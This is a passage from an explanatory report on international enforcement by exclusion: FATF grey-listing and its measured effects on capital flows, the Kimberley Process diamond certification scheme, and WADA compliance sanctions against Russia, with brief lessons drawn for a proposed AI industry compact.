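The best-known estimate comes from the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, including American interest rates, commodity prices and the country's own weaknesses. Including variants and combinations of these factors, they had 2,842 variables to choose from.

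They chose the control variables with lasso, a form of regression that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that included every variable selected in either round. Without the second round, they could have missed a factor that makes both listing and low investment more likely, and wrongly attributed its effect to listing.

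Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3 percent of quarterly GDP or a little more. People often misquote the total as a share of annual GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $400 billion, about the same as South Africa's, produces $100 billion a quarter, so it would receive about $7.6 billion less in each affected quarter.

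Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a much smaller effect. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, using data from 2000 to 2024. One of their methods extended the lasso approach. The other, regression discontinuity in time, compares flows just before and just after FATF publishes a decision, on the reasoning that little else is likely to change at that moment. Across their methods, inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and the drop at the date of publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The $400 billion economy would therefore lose between $1.2 billion and $2.6 billion a quarter. The losses were concentrated in developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

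Some earlier researchers found that listing had little or no effect. In 2009, Kudrle looked at 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on overall bank flows in 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki counted payment messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and found an effect only on incoming payments.

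| Study | Countries and years | Measure | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | Yearly growth in foreign bank claims | No consistent effect |
| Collin and colleagues | SWIFT users, 2004–2014 | Number of payments each month | 7–10% fewer received, no consistent change in those sent |
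| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows each quarter | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows each quarter | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. A fall that lasts two or three quarters can be missed in yearly figures, and a fall in only inflows or only outflows can be missed in totals that combine them. Kudrle also studied mostly years when the FATF used an older blacklist that worked differently from today's grey list.

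Timing is harder to deal with, because investors can read a bad evaluation long before FATF acts on it, and some leave early. Measuring only at the date of listing misses these early exits, while measuring over a longer period also picks up the effects of other events. Kida and Paetzold's result depends on the period chosen. Their main estimate covers three quarters either side of the listing. Using four quarters raises the estimated loss to 8.2 percent, and using one lowers it to 4.8 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 8.1 that overlaps the newer estimates.

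Listing is also rare, so a few countries can sway the average. Only 28 of the 81 countries in Kida and Paetzold's main analysis had ever been listed, and the quarters around a listing made up about 0.7 percent of their observations. The lower figures seem more reliable, since they rest on more listings and two quite different methods gave similar results. They may still understate the full cost, because the date-of-publication method is designed to exclude anything investors did before publication.

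Lagarda and Verastegui also found that flows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after a country left the list. They attribute this to the cost of rebuilding correspondent relationships, which banks end more quickly than they restore. The penalty therefore lasts longer than T in the earlier formula. This strengthens the threat but weakens the reward for reform, because a country's flows remain below their earlier level even after it has done everything FATF asked.

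### Whether listing changes laws

Morse tested whether listing changes behaviour, using data on when countries criminalised terrorist financing as FATF's standards require. Listed countries did so sooner than unlisted ones. She also looked for evidence of the market pressure she believed was responsible. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary of her results, listing reduced bank inflows by around 15 to 16 percent between 2010 and 2015 in a sample of 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed.

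Thailand's history fits her account. FATF listed it in 2010 and moved it to the harsher list in February 2012. Thailand passed a law against terrorist financing about a year later and was off both lists by June 2013.

The evidence has gaps. Ten grey-listed countries is a small sample for judging a market effect. Listed countries also get a detailed plan, regular meetings and expert advice, so some may have reformed faster because of this help. Every grey-listed government has also promised to reform, which sets it apart from governments that have promised nothing.

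FATF points to its overall record. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112, of which 85, about three in four, had made the required reforms and left the process, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That is an impressive rate for a body that cannot fine anyone, although FATF itself decides which reforms are enough.

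### South Africa on the list

FATF published its evaluation of South Africa in October 2021, after a decade in which politically connected businesspeople had looted state companies and few had gone to prison. The country received failing grades on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the threshold for a review. Its grades on all eleven practical measures were low or moderate.

The year of observation ran until October 2022. That December, shortly before FATF was due to decide, South Africa's parliament passed two laws that tightened the rules on terrorism, charities and trusts, and required companies to record their ultimate owners. Much as in the expulsion experiment, the threat had an effect before anyone carried it out.

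The new laws came too late to prevent the listing. On 24 February 2023 FATF put South Africa on the grey list with a plan of 22 items, the last due by January 2025. Most of the remaining work was to apply the laws. The government had to show, for example, that its inspectors were penalising firms that broke the rules and that its police were asking other countries for evidence.

Two years later, South Africa had completed 20 of the 22 items but was still on FATF's list. The remaining two required a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions, one for serious money laundering and the other for terrorist financing. Prosecutors need years to build a complicated case, far longer than the few weeks in which a parliament can pass a law.

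In June 2025 FATF accepted that South Africa had largely completed the plan, and its inspectors visited at the end of July. FATF removed South Africa from the grey list on 24 October 2025, 32 months after listing it, and removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria the same day. The European Union took South Africa off its own list early the next year. South Africa's next evaluation was already scheduled, so the government had reason to continue the prosecutions.

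### The first blacklist

FATF's current lists replaced an earlier one that it had to abandon. In June 2000 it named fifteen "Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories", including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein and Russia, and by the end of 2001 it had named 23. Several quickly passed new laws, and Myanmar, the last one remaining, left the list in October 2006.

FATF applied this list only to non-members. Its members evaluated one another separately and did not face the same public naming. Small financial centres complained that rich countries were punishing them under rules the centres had no part in writing. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, whose members include nearly every country and most of those on the list, were unwilling to help assess countries for a process that treated non-members differently. FATF wanted their help, so in 2002 it agreed to stop adding names.

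The review process that began in 2007 addressed part of the complaint. FATF members now go through the same evaluation as non-members and can be put on the same list, as Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have been. A listed country also has a say in its action plan. But none of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list after October 2026 is a FATF member in its own right, so they still have no vote in the body that decides when to remove them.

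### Countries with little left to lose

Iran and North Korea show the limits of market enforcement. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 but has not carried out most of it. FATF has called for countermeasures against it since February 2020, according to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*. By then American sanctions had driven away most foreign banks, and leaving the blacklist would not lift those sanctions.

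The reforms would also require Iran's government to give up something it values. FATF wants a law against terrorist financing that has no exceptions, while Iran has long sought to exempt armed groups it regards as resisting foreign occupation. In the earlier formula, G is large and V is small, so the threat has little force.

Iran has also found other ways to pay. Rudaw cites a Reuters investigation that traced at least $2 billion of military equipment into Iran since January 2025. Of the deals Reuters examined, 97 percent involved no transfer of currency.

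The restrictions still put a little pressure on Iran. President Masoud Pezeshkian has argued for cooperating with FATF because they hurt the economy, though hardliners in Tehran have resisted him. In October 2026, FATF acknowledged that Iran had re-engaged with it. North Korea has not re-engaged, and FATF reported that same month that the country had become more connected to the international financial system despite years of calls to isolate its banks.

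### Russia's suspension

FATF suspended Russia's membership on the day it grey-listed South Africa, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before. Russia could no longer take part in meetings or decisions. It still had to follow the standards and pay its contributions, and it stayed in the regional body for Eurasia, so its banks remained under outside scrutiny. FATF kept the suspension in place at its February 2026 plenary, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures*.

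Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, without success. Blacklisting needs consensus, and members such as China and India trade heavily with Russia. The published criteria were also a poor fit. Russia had lost its membership for invading Ukraine, but the criteria concern a country's defences against financial crime, and Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, had been fairly favourable.

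Suspension and blacklisting work separately. Suspension took away Russia's seat but gave banks no new instructions, and Western governments imposed the sanctions that cut off many Russian banks. Blacklisting would have affected banks in countries that have imposed no sanctions of their own, and some of those countries had a say in whether to blacklist Russia.

### Paper compliance and the cost to poor countries

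A government that wants to leave the grey list has a strong incentive to do what the evaluators measure. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argued in 2025 that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear economic costs. Panama, for instance, left the list in 2016, returned in 2019 and left again in 2023.

FATF has tried to deal with this by grading results as well as laws. The evaluation round that began in late 2025 puts more weight on how systems work in practice, and South Africa's last two items show that FATF can keep a country listed until it prosecutes. Still, prosecutions are only a step towards reducing crime. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results show pressure on countries' finances, not that listing reduces money laundering.

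Poor countries are ill-equipped to meet these demands. They have few trained investigators, and their banks depend on a few foreign partners. In 2023, De Koker and colleagues linked grey-listing to falls in development aid and multilateral lending, which would mean public lenders pull back along with private ones. Yet large sums of laundered money are more likely to pass through a major financial centre than through Haiti or South Sudan.

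FATF changed its criteria in response in October 2024 (FATF 2024). A country with poor grades now gets priority for review if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector holds more than $10 billion in assets, up from a guideline of $5 billion. FATF will leave out the countries that the United Nations classes as least developed unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years of observation instead of one. It expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the new round. It also defended the process, arguing that illicit money does the most damage in the poorest countries and that a listed country gets expert guidance on where to spend its limited resources.

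Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, said FATF's reform should come with higher standards for the international financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows" (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). The reform spares some weak countries from listing but does not by itself make strong countries more likely to be listed.

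### Laws turned against civil society

Some governments have used FATF's authority for their own purposes. *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (Reimer, 2026) collects cases in which politicians justified restrictions on charities and campaign groups as measures against money laundering or terrorism. Slovakia's government presented a bill on non-profit organisations as a response to FATF's recommendations, and the constitutional court later struck down the law. In Hungary, a bill of May 2025 would have made banks watch for foreign donations to civil society groups. Banks would also have had to subject the groups' senior executives to the personal checks reserved for politicians and others at high risk of corruption. The Hungarian bankers' association said that nobody could comply with the bill.

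Neither country was on the grey list, so the threat of listing cannot explain these bills. Zimbabwe is a clearer case, because its government promoted a bill to control private voluntary organisations while FATF was monitoring the country. Appeals to the World Bank helped delay that bill until it lapsed when the parliament's term ended, but a new version became law in 2025.

FATF has responded by narrowing its own rules. In 2023 it revised its recommendation on non-profit organisations to say that restrictions should be proportionate and aimed only at groups at real risk of terrorist abuse. Its public statements now remind governments not to disrupt legitimate charities. Reimer credits civil society groups with winning reforms of this kind and suggests that they use FATF's influence over its members to get abusive laws withdrawn. FATF could use its existing penalty for this. Its evaluators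 could mark a country down for restricting charities without good reason, which would add to the country's risk of being grey-listed.

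## The Kimberley Process for diamonds

The Kimberley Process is an international scheme meant to stop rebel armies from selling diamonds. Its members may not trade rough (uncut) diamonds with any country outside it, so it has its own penalty, whereas FATF depends on banks to punish the countries it names. A country that mines or cuts diamonds has a lot to lose by leaving. But any member can block a penalty, and the scheme has removed or suspended only countries with a small share of the trade.

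In the 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for much of their fighting with diamonds. Global Witness, a British campaign group, exposed the Angolan trade in 1998, and diamond companies began to fear a consumer boycott. Governments, companies and campaigners met in the South African town of Kimberley in May 2000, and the scheme they negotiated started on 1 January 2003. As *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (KP Civil Society Coalition, 2015) explains, each government that joins makes a political promise to write the rules into its own law, but no treaty requires it to. Sixty participants now represent 86 countries, with the European Union counting as one participant. Companies and campaign groups attend as observers and sit on inspection teams.

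### Certificates, inspections and the trade ban

Under the rules in the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), an exporting government seals each shipment of rough diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate that the stones are conflict-free. The importing government checks the contents against the certificate and confirms that they have arrived. In 2022 the scheme certified 121.5 million carats, worth $16.3 billion, according to IDEX Online's *UN Renews Support for Kimberley Process* (2024).

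Members detect cheating partly by comparing trade and mining figures. Every member government reports its diamond trade each quarter and its mining output twice a year. If Sierra Leone reports sending a certain weight of diamonds to the EU, the EU should report receiving the same weight. A country that exports more diamonds than it mines and imports is probably passing off foreign diamonds as its own.

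Peer review is the other check. About every three years, a team from three other governments, the industry and a campaign group visits each member. The members can also send a special review mission when they see "credible indications of significant non-compliance", but only if the accused country agrees to the mission, the size of the team and its terms of reference.

The ban on trade with non-participants makes membership financially valuable. Like the trade provisions of the Montreal Protocol, it adds a private benefit to a public one. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that India cuts and polishes more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds and imported about $11 billion of rough stones in 2025. An expelled country can't legally sell to India, or to the trading centres of Antwerp and Dubai. Diamond exports can be a large part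 of a poor producer's economy. In 2012 the Central African Republic exported 371,000 carats worth $62.1 million, about half of its total exports, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels* (2014).

Some of that money still comes in after a country loses its membership. Diamonds are small and easy to smuggle, so miners can still sell them, though usually for less. The government loses its export taxes, and smugglers can buy stones cheaply.

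World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would normally forbid such a ban, because they require members to treat one another's goods alike and not to prohibit imports or exports. In May 2003 the WTO waived these rules for bans on diamond trade with non-participants, according to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003). This first waiver did not cover bans on trade with fellow participants, and it ran to the end of 2006. The WTO later renewed it, and in December 2024 its General Council had a request for a further extension on its agenda, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

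### How consensus limits the penalties

The founding document has no procedure for expelling a member. It requires participants to "reach decisions by consensus". If they can't, the chair, which usually rotates every year, holds consultations, but there is no provision for a vote if those fail. In 2007 the members agreed on a way to suspend one another, but by 2015 they had still not defined the "serious non-compliance" that would justify it.

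Because the accused country takes part in the decision, the scheme has often settled for penalties that the country accepts. Brazil stopped its own exports for six months in 2006 after a campaign group uncovered fraud. Campaigners also documented major violations in Venezuela in 2006, but the members could not agree to remove it. In 2008 Venezuela "separated" itself from the scheme, promising not to trade rough diamonds until it had working controls. Years later it was still reporting zero exports, although its miners were still digging. The KP Civil Society Coalition thought smugglers were probably taking most of the stones into Guyana and Brazil, where they could enter the certified trade.

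Four cases show what consensus has allowed and prevented.

| Country | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo | Removed in 2004 | Readmitted in November 2007 |
| Zimbabwe | Supervised exports from the Marange fields, November 2009 | Exports approved in November 2011 |
| Central African Republic | Suspended in May 2013 | Exports from approved zones after 2015, full readmission in November 2024 |
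| Russia | None | Still a member; the G7 countries and the EU have imposed their own bans |

### The Republic of Congo

In 2004 a review mission found that the Republic of Congo was exporting far more diamonds than it mined or legally imported. Its officials were certifying stones whose origin they could not explain. The members concluded that its participation "threatened the integrity" of the scheme and dropped it from the list of participants. It rejoined in November 2007 after meeting their conditions. The KP Civil Society Coalition calls the Republic of Congo the only country the scheme has expelled. However, Lebanon also lost its place in 2004, for failing to pass the required law, and regained it the next year.

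This was an easy case. The evidence was in the trade figures, so nobody had to judge the government's motives, and the country mined so few diamonds that other members lost little by shutting it out. The threat also seems to have worked, since the government reformed its controls to regain access to the market.

### Zimbabwe and the Marange fields

Zimbabwe was harder to punish. In 2006 prospectors found a huge deposit at Marange, in the east of the country, and tens of thousands of diggers arrived. The authorities took over the fields by force in 2008, and at least 200 diggers died. In 2009 a Kimberley Process review mission recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months.

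The members met in Namibia that November and chose a work plan instead. Zimbabwe kept its membership, but a monitor appointed by the scheme had to approve exports from Marange, and a local campaign group reported on human rights there. Army units still controlled much of the digging, and smugglers took many of the stones out through Mozambique.

In June 2010 a meeting on whether to approve Zimbabwe's diamond exports ended in stalemate. *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval* (Omar, 2010) reported that Zimbabwe had millions of carats ready to sell and threatened to sell them without approval. This was a stronger threat than a small producer could have made, because so many uncertified stones on the market would have made every other member's certificates less useful. Selling outside the scheme would also have cost Zimbabwe money.

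The chair that year, a Congolese official named Mathieu Yamba, then acted without an agreement and told Zimbabwe in March 2011 that it could export immediately. The US threatened anyone who bought the stones, because a state company that part-owned the mines was under US sanctions (Rukuni 2011, *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*). The EU protested too, and for some months two of the largest members disputed the chair's right to approve the exports. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, advised traders to avoid Marange stones until their status was clearer (Diamond World, *WDC Issues Advisory to International Diamond Industry*). The November 2011 plenary in Kinshasa settled the dispute by approving exports, and the work plan ended.

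Zimbabwe breached the scheme by failing to control smuggling. The killings at Marange were not a breach, because the scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments, and Zimbabwe's own government carried out the killings.

### Global Witness leaves

Global Witness, which had done as much as anyone to bring the scheme about, left in December 2011. It argued that keeping an abusive government in the scheme certifies that government's goods as clean. Once Marange stones had certificates, a jeweller in New York could not tell them from stones mined peacefully in Botswana. On that argument, a scheme that refuses to expel abusers would be worse than no scheme, because its certificates give buyers who might have been suspicious an official reason not to be. Global Witness also cited the scheme's weak response to Venezuela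 and its failure to stop rebel diamonds leaving Côte d'Ivoire.

Other campaign groups stayed in the scheme, arguing that members have to publish figures and admit inspectors, while governments outside it can refuse both. The KP Civil Society Coalition called the scheme "too important to fail" for the millions of people in poor countries who depend on diamonds. It credited the scheme with part of the fall in conflict diamonds, from as much as 15 percent of world production in the 1990s to less than 1 percent. Several of the wars had also ended by then, which would have reduced the share anyway.

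Ghana's case is better evidence for engagement. In 2006 UN experts reported that diamonds from rebel-held parts of Côte d'Ivoire were reaching the market through Ghana. A review mission found the Ghanaian government willing to cooperate and recommended that Ghana keep its membership. From then until 2011, an independent expert examined every shipment before it left the country. If the members had expelled Ghana, it would have had no obligation to let that expert in.

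The case of Zimbabwe supports Global Witness's argument. Zimbabwe's government did not cooperate as Ghana's had, and the scheme stopped supervising Marange without having ended the abuses. Ghana's case turned out differently because an outsider had to examine every stone before it got a certificate. A group can keep an offender as a member, subject to inspection, and still withhold the approval that customers rely on. An AI compact could do the same with a company that broke the rules by forbidding it to advertise its models as meeting the group's standards.

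### Smuggling from the Central African Republic

In March 2013 a rebel coalition called the Séléka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. Rebels already held diamond mines in the east. The Kimberley members suspended the country on 23 May 2013, the first time they had used the 2007 mechanism. The scheme was designed for this kind of war, and there was no powerful government to object.

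The panel monitoring UN Security Council sanctions on the country reported in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (2014) that the suspension had led to a "rapid increase" in smuggling. It estimated that smugglers had taken out about 140,000 more carats, worth $24 million, because of the suspension. A former mines minister said that 80 percent of production was leaving the country illegally.

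The panel had to estimate the weight of smuggled diamonds indirectly because nobody records it. It started from official exports in early 2013, then allowed for a slowdown in mining and for the stones that licensed dealers had bought and stored. The suspension came two months after the coup, and war would probably have pushed some of this trade into smuggling even if the scheme had done nothing.

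The suspension weakened official oversight. Before it, a dealer who wanted to export had to bring the stones to the government, which valued, taxed and recorded them. Afterwards no dealer could export legally, so officials lost the records and the taxes. Licensed dealers could still buy diamonds and keep them in the capital, Bangui, where inspectors counted the stock. The largest, Sodiam, held 48,231 carats by July 2014. It twice prepared a parcel that it was not allowed to export and paid the export tax anyway, because the government needed the money to run its mining services.

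Dealers who could only store diamonds struggled to compete with smugglers who could sell them. In six weeks in 2014, Sodiam bought 442 carats around Berberati, a mining town near the border with Cameroon, which the regional director of mines said was a small fraction of the area's output. Sodiam had told its suppliers not to buy from armed groups, but its managing director pointed out that anyone it turned away could easily sell to traffickers.

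Armed groups kept making money. At Sam-Ouandja, a mining town in the east, Séléka forces charged $100 for each aircraft that landed, and diamond traders paid them a daily allowance to guard their premises. In the west, members of the rival anti-balaka militias worked as diggers and middlemen.

Some of the diamonds appear to have re-entered the certified trade. In May 2014 Belgian authorities seized parcels in Antwerp that had arrived from Dubai with Kimberley certificates. The scheme's diamond experts examined photographs and thought it highly probable that the stones came from the Central African Republic. The panel traced many of the shipments behind these parcels to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where officials suggested that somebody had swapped the stones in Dubai. The Antwerp company due to receive them denied any part in smuggling. At least one member had certified diamonds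 that its controls should have caught, and suspending one country could not fix the controls in the others.

In 2015 the members agreed to let exports resume from zones that met the scheme's requirements and were free of rebel control. The first approved zones were all in the south-west. This rewarded the government for restoring order in one region before the whole country was at peace, but it depended on officials being able to tell which zone a stone had come from. In November 2019 the members revised the arrangement for a trial year but kept strict monitoring of exports, according to the World Diamond Council's *Steps you need to take due to the restructuring by Kimberley Process* (2019).

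The members lifted the remaining restrictions on 15 November 2024, eleven years after the suspension. Most people in the room stood and cheered (JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*). A month earlier, the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, had warned that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas. A draft resolution before the UN General Assembly, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025), welcomed the decision but noted that it was subject to "enhanced vigilance".

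### Russia stays in

After the Central African Republic returned, the scheme no longer classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds. Russia, which mines nearly a third of the world's diamonds, was then in the third year of its full-scale war in Ukraine.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not break the Kimberley rules, because their definition of conflict diamonds covers only rebel movements. Ukraine, Britain and others wanted the members at least to discuss what the war meant for the diamond trade. Russia refused, and the UK government accused it of having "abused the rules around consensus" in *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). At the UN in April 2024, Russia's representative accused Western countries of sabotaging cooperation on diamonds "to serve their own geopolitical interests", according to Africanews' *UN assembly adopts resolution supporting ongoing efforts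 to eliminate blood diamonds trade* (2024).

The Kimberley Process decides by consensus, so Russia can block both a penalty against itself and any change to the definition of conflict diamonds that would make its conduct an offence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, also decides by consensus.

The G7 countries and the EU therefore acted on their own. In *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2024), the EU's diplomatic service linked their ban on Russian diamonds directly to Russia's objections inside the scheme. The EU began phasing in its ban on 1 January 2024. The United States set cut-off dates of 1 March 2024 for stones of one carat or more and 1 September for those of half a carat or more. It still allows some imports of stones that left Russia before those dates. *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the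 United States extended this exception to September 2027.

These governments could act without consensus because their citizens buy so much of the world's diamond jewellery. The European Commission (2025) says that a ban works only if a major part of the retail market adopts it. A ban also depends on knowing where a stone was mined. Kimberley certificates are little help with this because they cover only rough diamonds, and some give a parcel's origin only as "mixed". Russia is still a member, so it can sell certified stones to India and other countries that have not joined the ban.

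### The New Delhi plenary

Members have tried for years to widen the definition of a conflict diamond. The African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording in May 2025, and the World Diamond Council said it had broad support. But the plenary in Dubai that November failed to agree. The council blamed a small number of participants (Parker, 2025, *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*), while the KP Civil Society Coalition said vetoes had come from all sides.

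Members again failed to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds at the most recent plenary, held in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and the meeting ended without a communiqué. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, opened by telling delegates, "We don't need three more years of back and forth." In his closing speech, he said that the definition was still open and that the council would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take it up. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, the KP Civil Society Coalition said members could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were financing Russia's war.

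The scheme's routine work continues. The monitoring group finished six review visit reports during the year, and members submitted 54 annual reports for 2025. The plenary adopted four decisions, listed in IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026): two on funding for the secretariat, one on what to do when there is no vice-chair, and one selecting Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028.

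## World Anti-Doping Agency sanctions on Russia

Russia cannot veto penalties against itself in sport, as it can in the Kimberley Process. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on doping, an independent committee recommends penalties for organisations that break them, and a court settles any dispute. Under this system, Russia lost its flag and anthem at two Olympic Games. Its athletes competed at both anyway, and its national anti-doping agency was still in breach of the rules in November 2026.

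### How WADA gets its force

Governments and the Olympic movement set up WADA in 1999 and share its costs equally. WADA runs no competitions, so it can't bar anyone from them. Its rulebook, the *World Anti-Doping Code* (2021), first took effect in 2004, and the next revision applies from 1 January 2027, according to Pokidaev's *WADA Executive Committee to Meet in Astana Ahead of 2027 Anti-Doping Code* (2026).

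The Code works because each level of sport imposes it on the level below. WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2018) describes these requirements. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) recognises only sports federations and national Olympic committees that comply with the Code. Each international federation requires the same of its national members, and athletes must accept the anti-doping rules before they can compete. National anti-doping agencies, which run testing in their own countries, also sign the Code.

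Governments cannot sign the World Anti-Doping Code, because it is an agreement among sports bodies and anti-doping agencies. They support it through a 2005 UNESCO treaty instead. A government that wants to host the Olympics has a reason to join the treaty, since the IOC may accept bids only from countries that have joined it and whose national anti-doping agency complies with the Code.

Once a finding of non-compliance is final, every signatory must apply the penalties, and refusing to do so is itself a serious breach. This is external outcasting, like the pressure that banks put on grey-listed countries, except that a bank, unlike a federation, can decide for itself how to treat a customer in South Africa. The penalty is also heavy for most athletes, who have no other competition comparable to the Olympics.

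### What happened to testing in 2016

In November 2015 a commission led by Dick Pound, WADA's first president, reported that Russian coaches, officials and laboratory staff had helped athletes dope and avoid detection. WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, non-compliant on 18 November, and RUSADA stopped testing. Its director general and other key staff resigned the following month.

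UK Anti-Doping agreed to organise tests in Russia, using private companies to collect the samples. The parties signed an agreement on 20 January 2016, and the British programme began on 15 February, almost three months after the suspension. International federations kept testing Russian athletes in the meantime, but not enough to replace the lost tests. WADA's *Status of Russia Testing* (2016) counted 2,244 tests on Russian athletes between 18 November and 5 May, down two-thirds from 6,890 in the same months a year earlier.

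WADA's *Update on the status of Russia testing* (2016) gave the results of the British programme up to 29 May.

| Outcome | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Conducted | 455 |
| Not collected, for example because the athlete was unavailable | 73 |
| Declined or cancelled because the collectors lacked capacity | 669 |
| Declined or cancelled because the athlete's location changed | 25 |
| Declined or cancelled because the athlete had retired | 2 |
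| Declined or cancelled for other reasons | 40 |

For every test the British programme carried out, about 1.6 others were declined or cancelled. Nine in ten of these were lost because the private companies had too few people in Russia. RUSADA made the shortage worse by paying the companies late, which led them to do far less testing for five weeks.

Collectors who did go to test athletes were often obstructed. Some athletes gave addresses in closed military cities, where armed agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, threatened collectors with expulsion from the country. One runner left the stadium in the middle of her race and could not be found. Another hid a container inside her body, presumably filled with clean urine, and tried to bribe the collector when it leaked. Athletes at the national weightlifting championships went untested because the event took place in a restricted-access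 city where the testing companies would not go. Customs officers appeared to have opened packages of samples bound for foreign laboratories.

The two-thirds fall in testing overstates how much real monitoring was lost to the suspension, because many of the earlier samples had gone to a Moscow laboratory that hid positive results. The 455 British-run tests produced 52 positive findings, 50 of them involving meldonium, a heart drug that WADA had banned only that January. Even so, WADA had removed a corrupt monitor without having a replacement ready, so for several months before the Rio Olympics, athletes who wanted to dope were much less likely to be tested.

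### The 2018 compliance standard

WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant in 2015 but had little control over what followed. It asked the IOC to keep the whole Russian team out of the Rio Olympics. The IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 270 Russians competed. The International Paralympic Committee, faced with much the same evidence, banned the entire Russian team from the Rio Paralympics.

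The standard that took effect on 1 April 2018 was meant to make the penalties more predictable. It sorts the Code's requirements into three categories and gives a signatory time to correct a fault before WADA takes formal action.

| Category | Example of a requirement | Time to correct it | First penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Testing athletes without warning; answering WADA's requests for information | Up to 3 months | Outside supervision or takeover of testing; no hosting of the Olympics; no flag, officials or national team at the next Games |
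| High priority | Keeping a record of who has handled each sample | Up to 6 months | Outside supervision or takeover of testing; no hosting of the Olympics |
| Other | Telling athletes when to renew permission for a medicine | Up to 9 months | Monitoring and help, at the signatory's expense |

In all three categories a signatory also loses WADA funding and its places on WADA's committees. Penalties increase if it still fails to comply. For example, a country that has not corrected a high-priority fault after another year can lose its team's place at the next Games. The serious penalties are all forms of exclusion. WADA can fine a signatory only for a critical breach with aggravating factors such as a cover-up, and the fine cannot exceed the lower of $100,000 and a tenth of the signatory's annual income.

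A signatory that misses its first deadline gets a final one of up to three months. If it misses that too, the case goes to the Compliance Review Committee, whose members must be politically neutral and withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest. The review committee recommends a penalty to WADA's executive committee, where governments and sports bodies have equal numbers of seats. If the executive committee disagrees, it must send the case back, and it can make its own decision only after rejecting a second recommendation. Urgent cases can skip the early steps.

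The accused signatory then has 21 days to dispute the charge. If it does, WADA must prove its case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Lausanne. Each side names one of the three arbitrators, and those two choose the panel's president from a special list. WADA need only show that a breach is more likely than not. No penalty takes effect until the court orders it, although the court can impose temporary measures when an event is close.

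Unlike the consensus rules of FATF and the Kimberley Process, this procedure does not let the accused or its allies block a penalty by objecting. A similar procedure for AI would also answer part of Aidan Gomez's objection to the AI companies' plan, that a few rivals would write the rules. OpenAI or Google could accuse a competitor of breaking an AI compact, but arbitrators would decide whether it had.

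The 2018 standard also addresses the problems of 2016. Penalties must leave as little gap as practicable in the protection of clean athletes. An outside body can take over a suspended agency's testing, and the agency must pay for visits in advance where the cost is known. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* keeps both the review committee and the fast procedure.

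### The Moscow laboratory data

Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory, fled to the United States and in 2016 described how the Russian state had helped its athletes cheat. He said that at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, his staff passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, and security officers helped swap the contents for clean urine. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and confirmed that the state had been involved.

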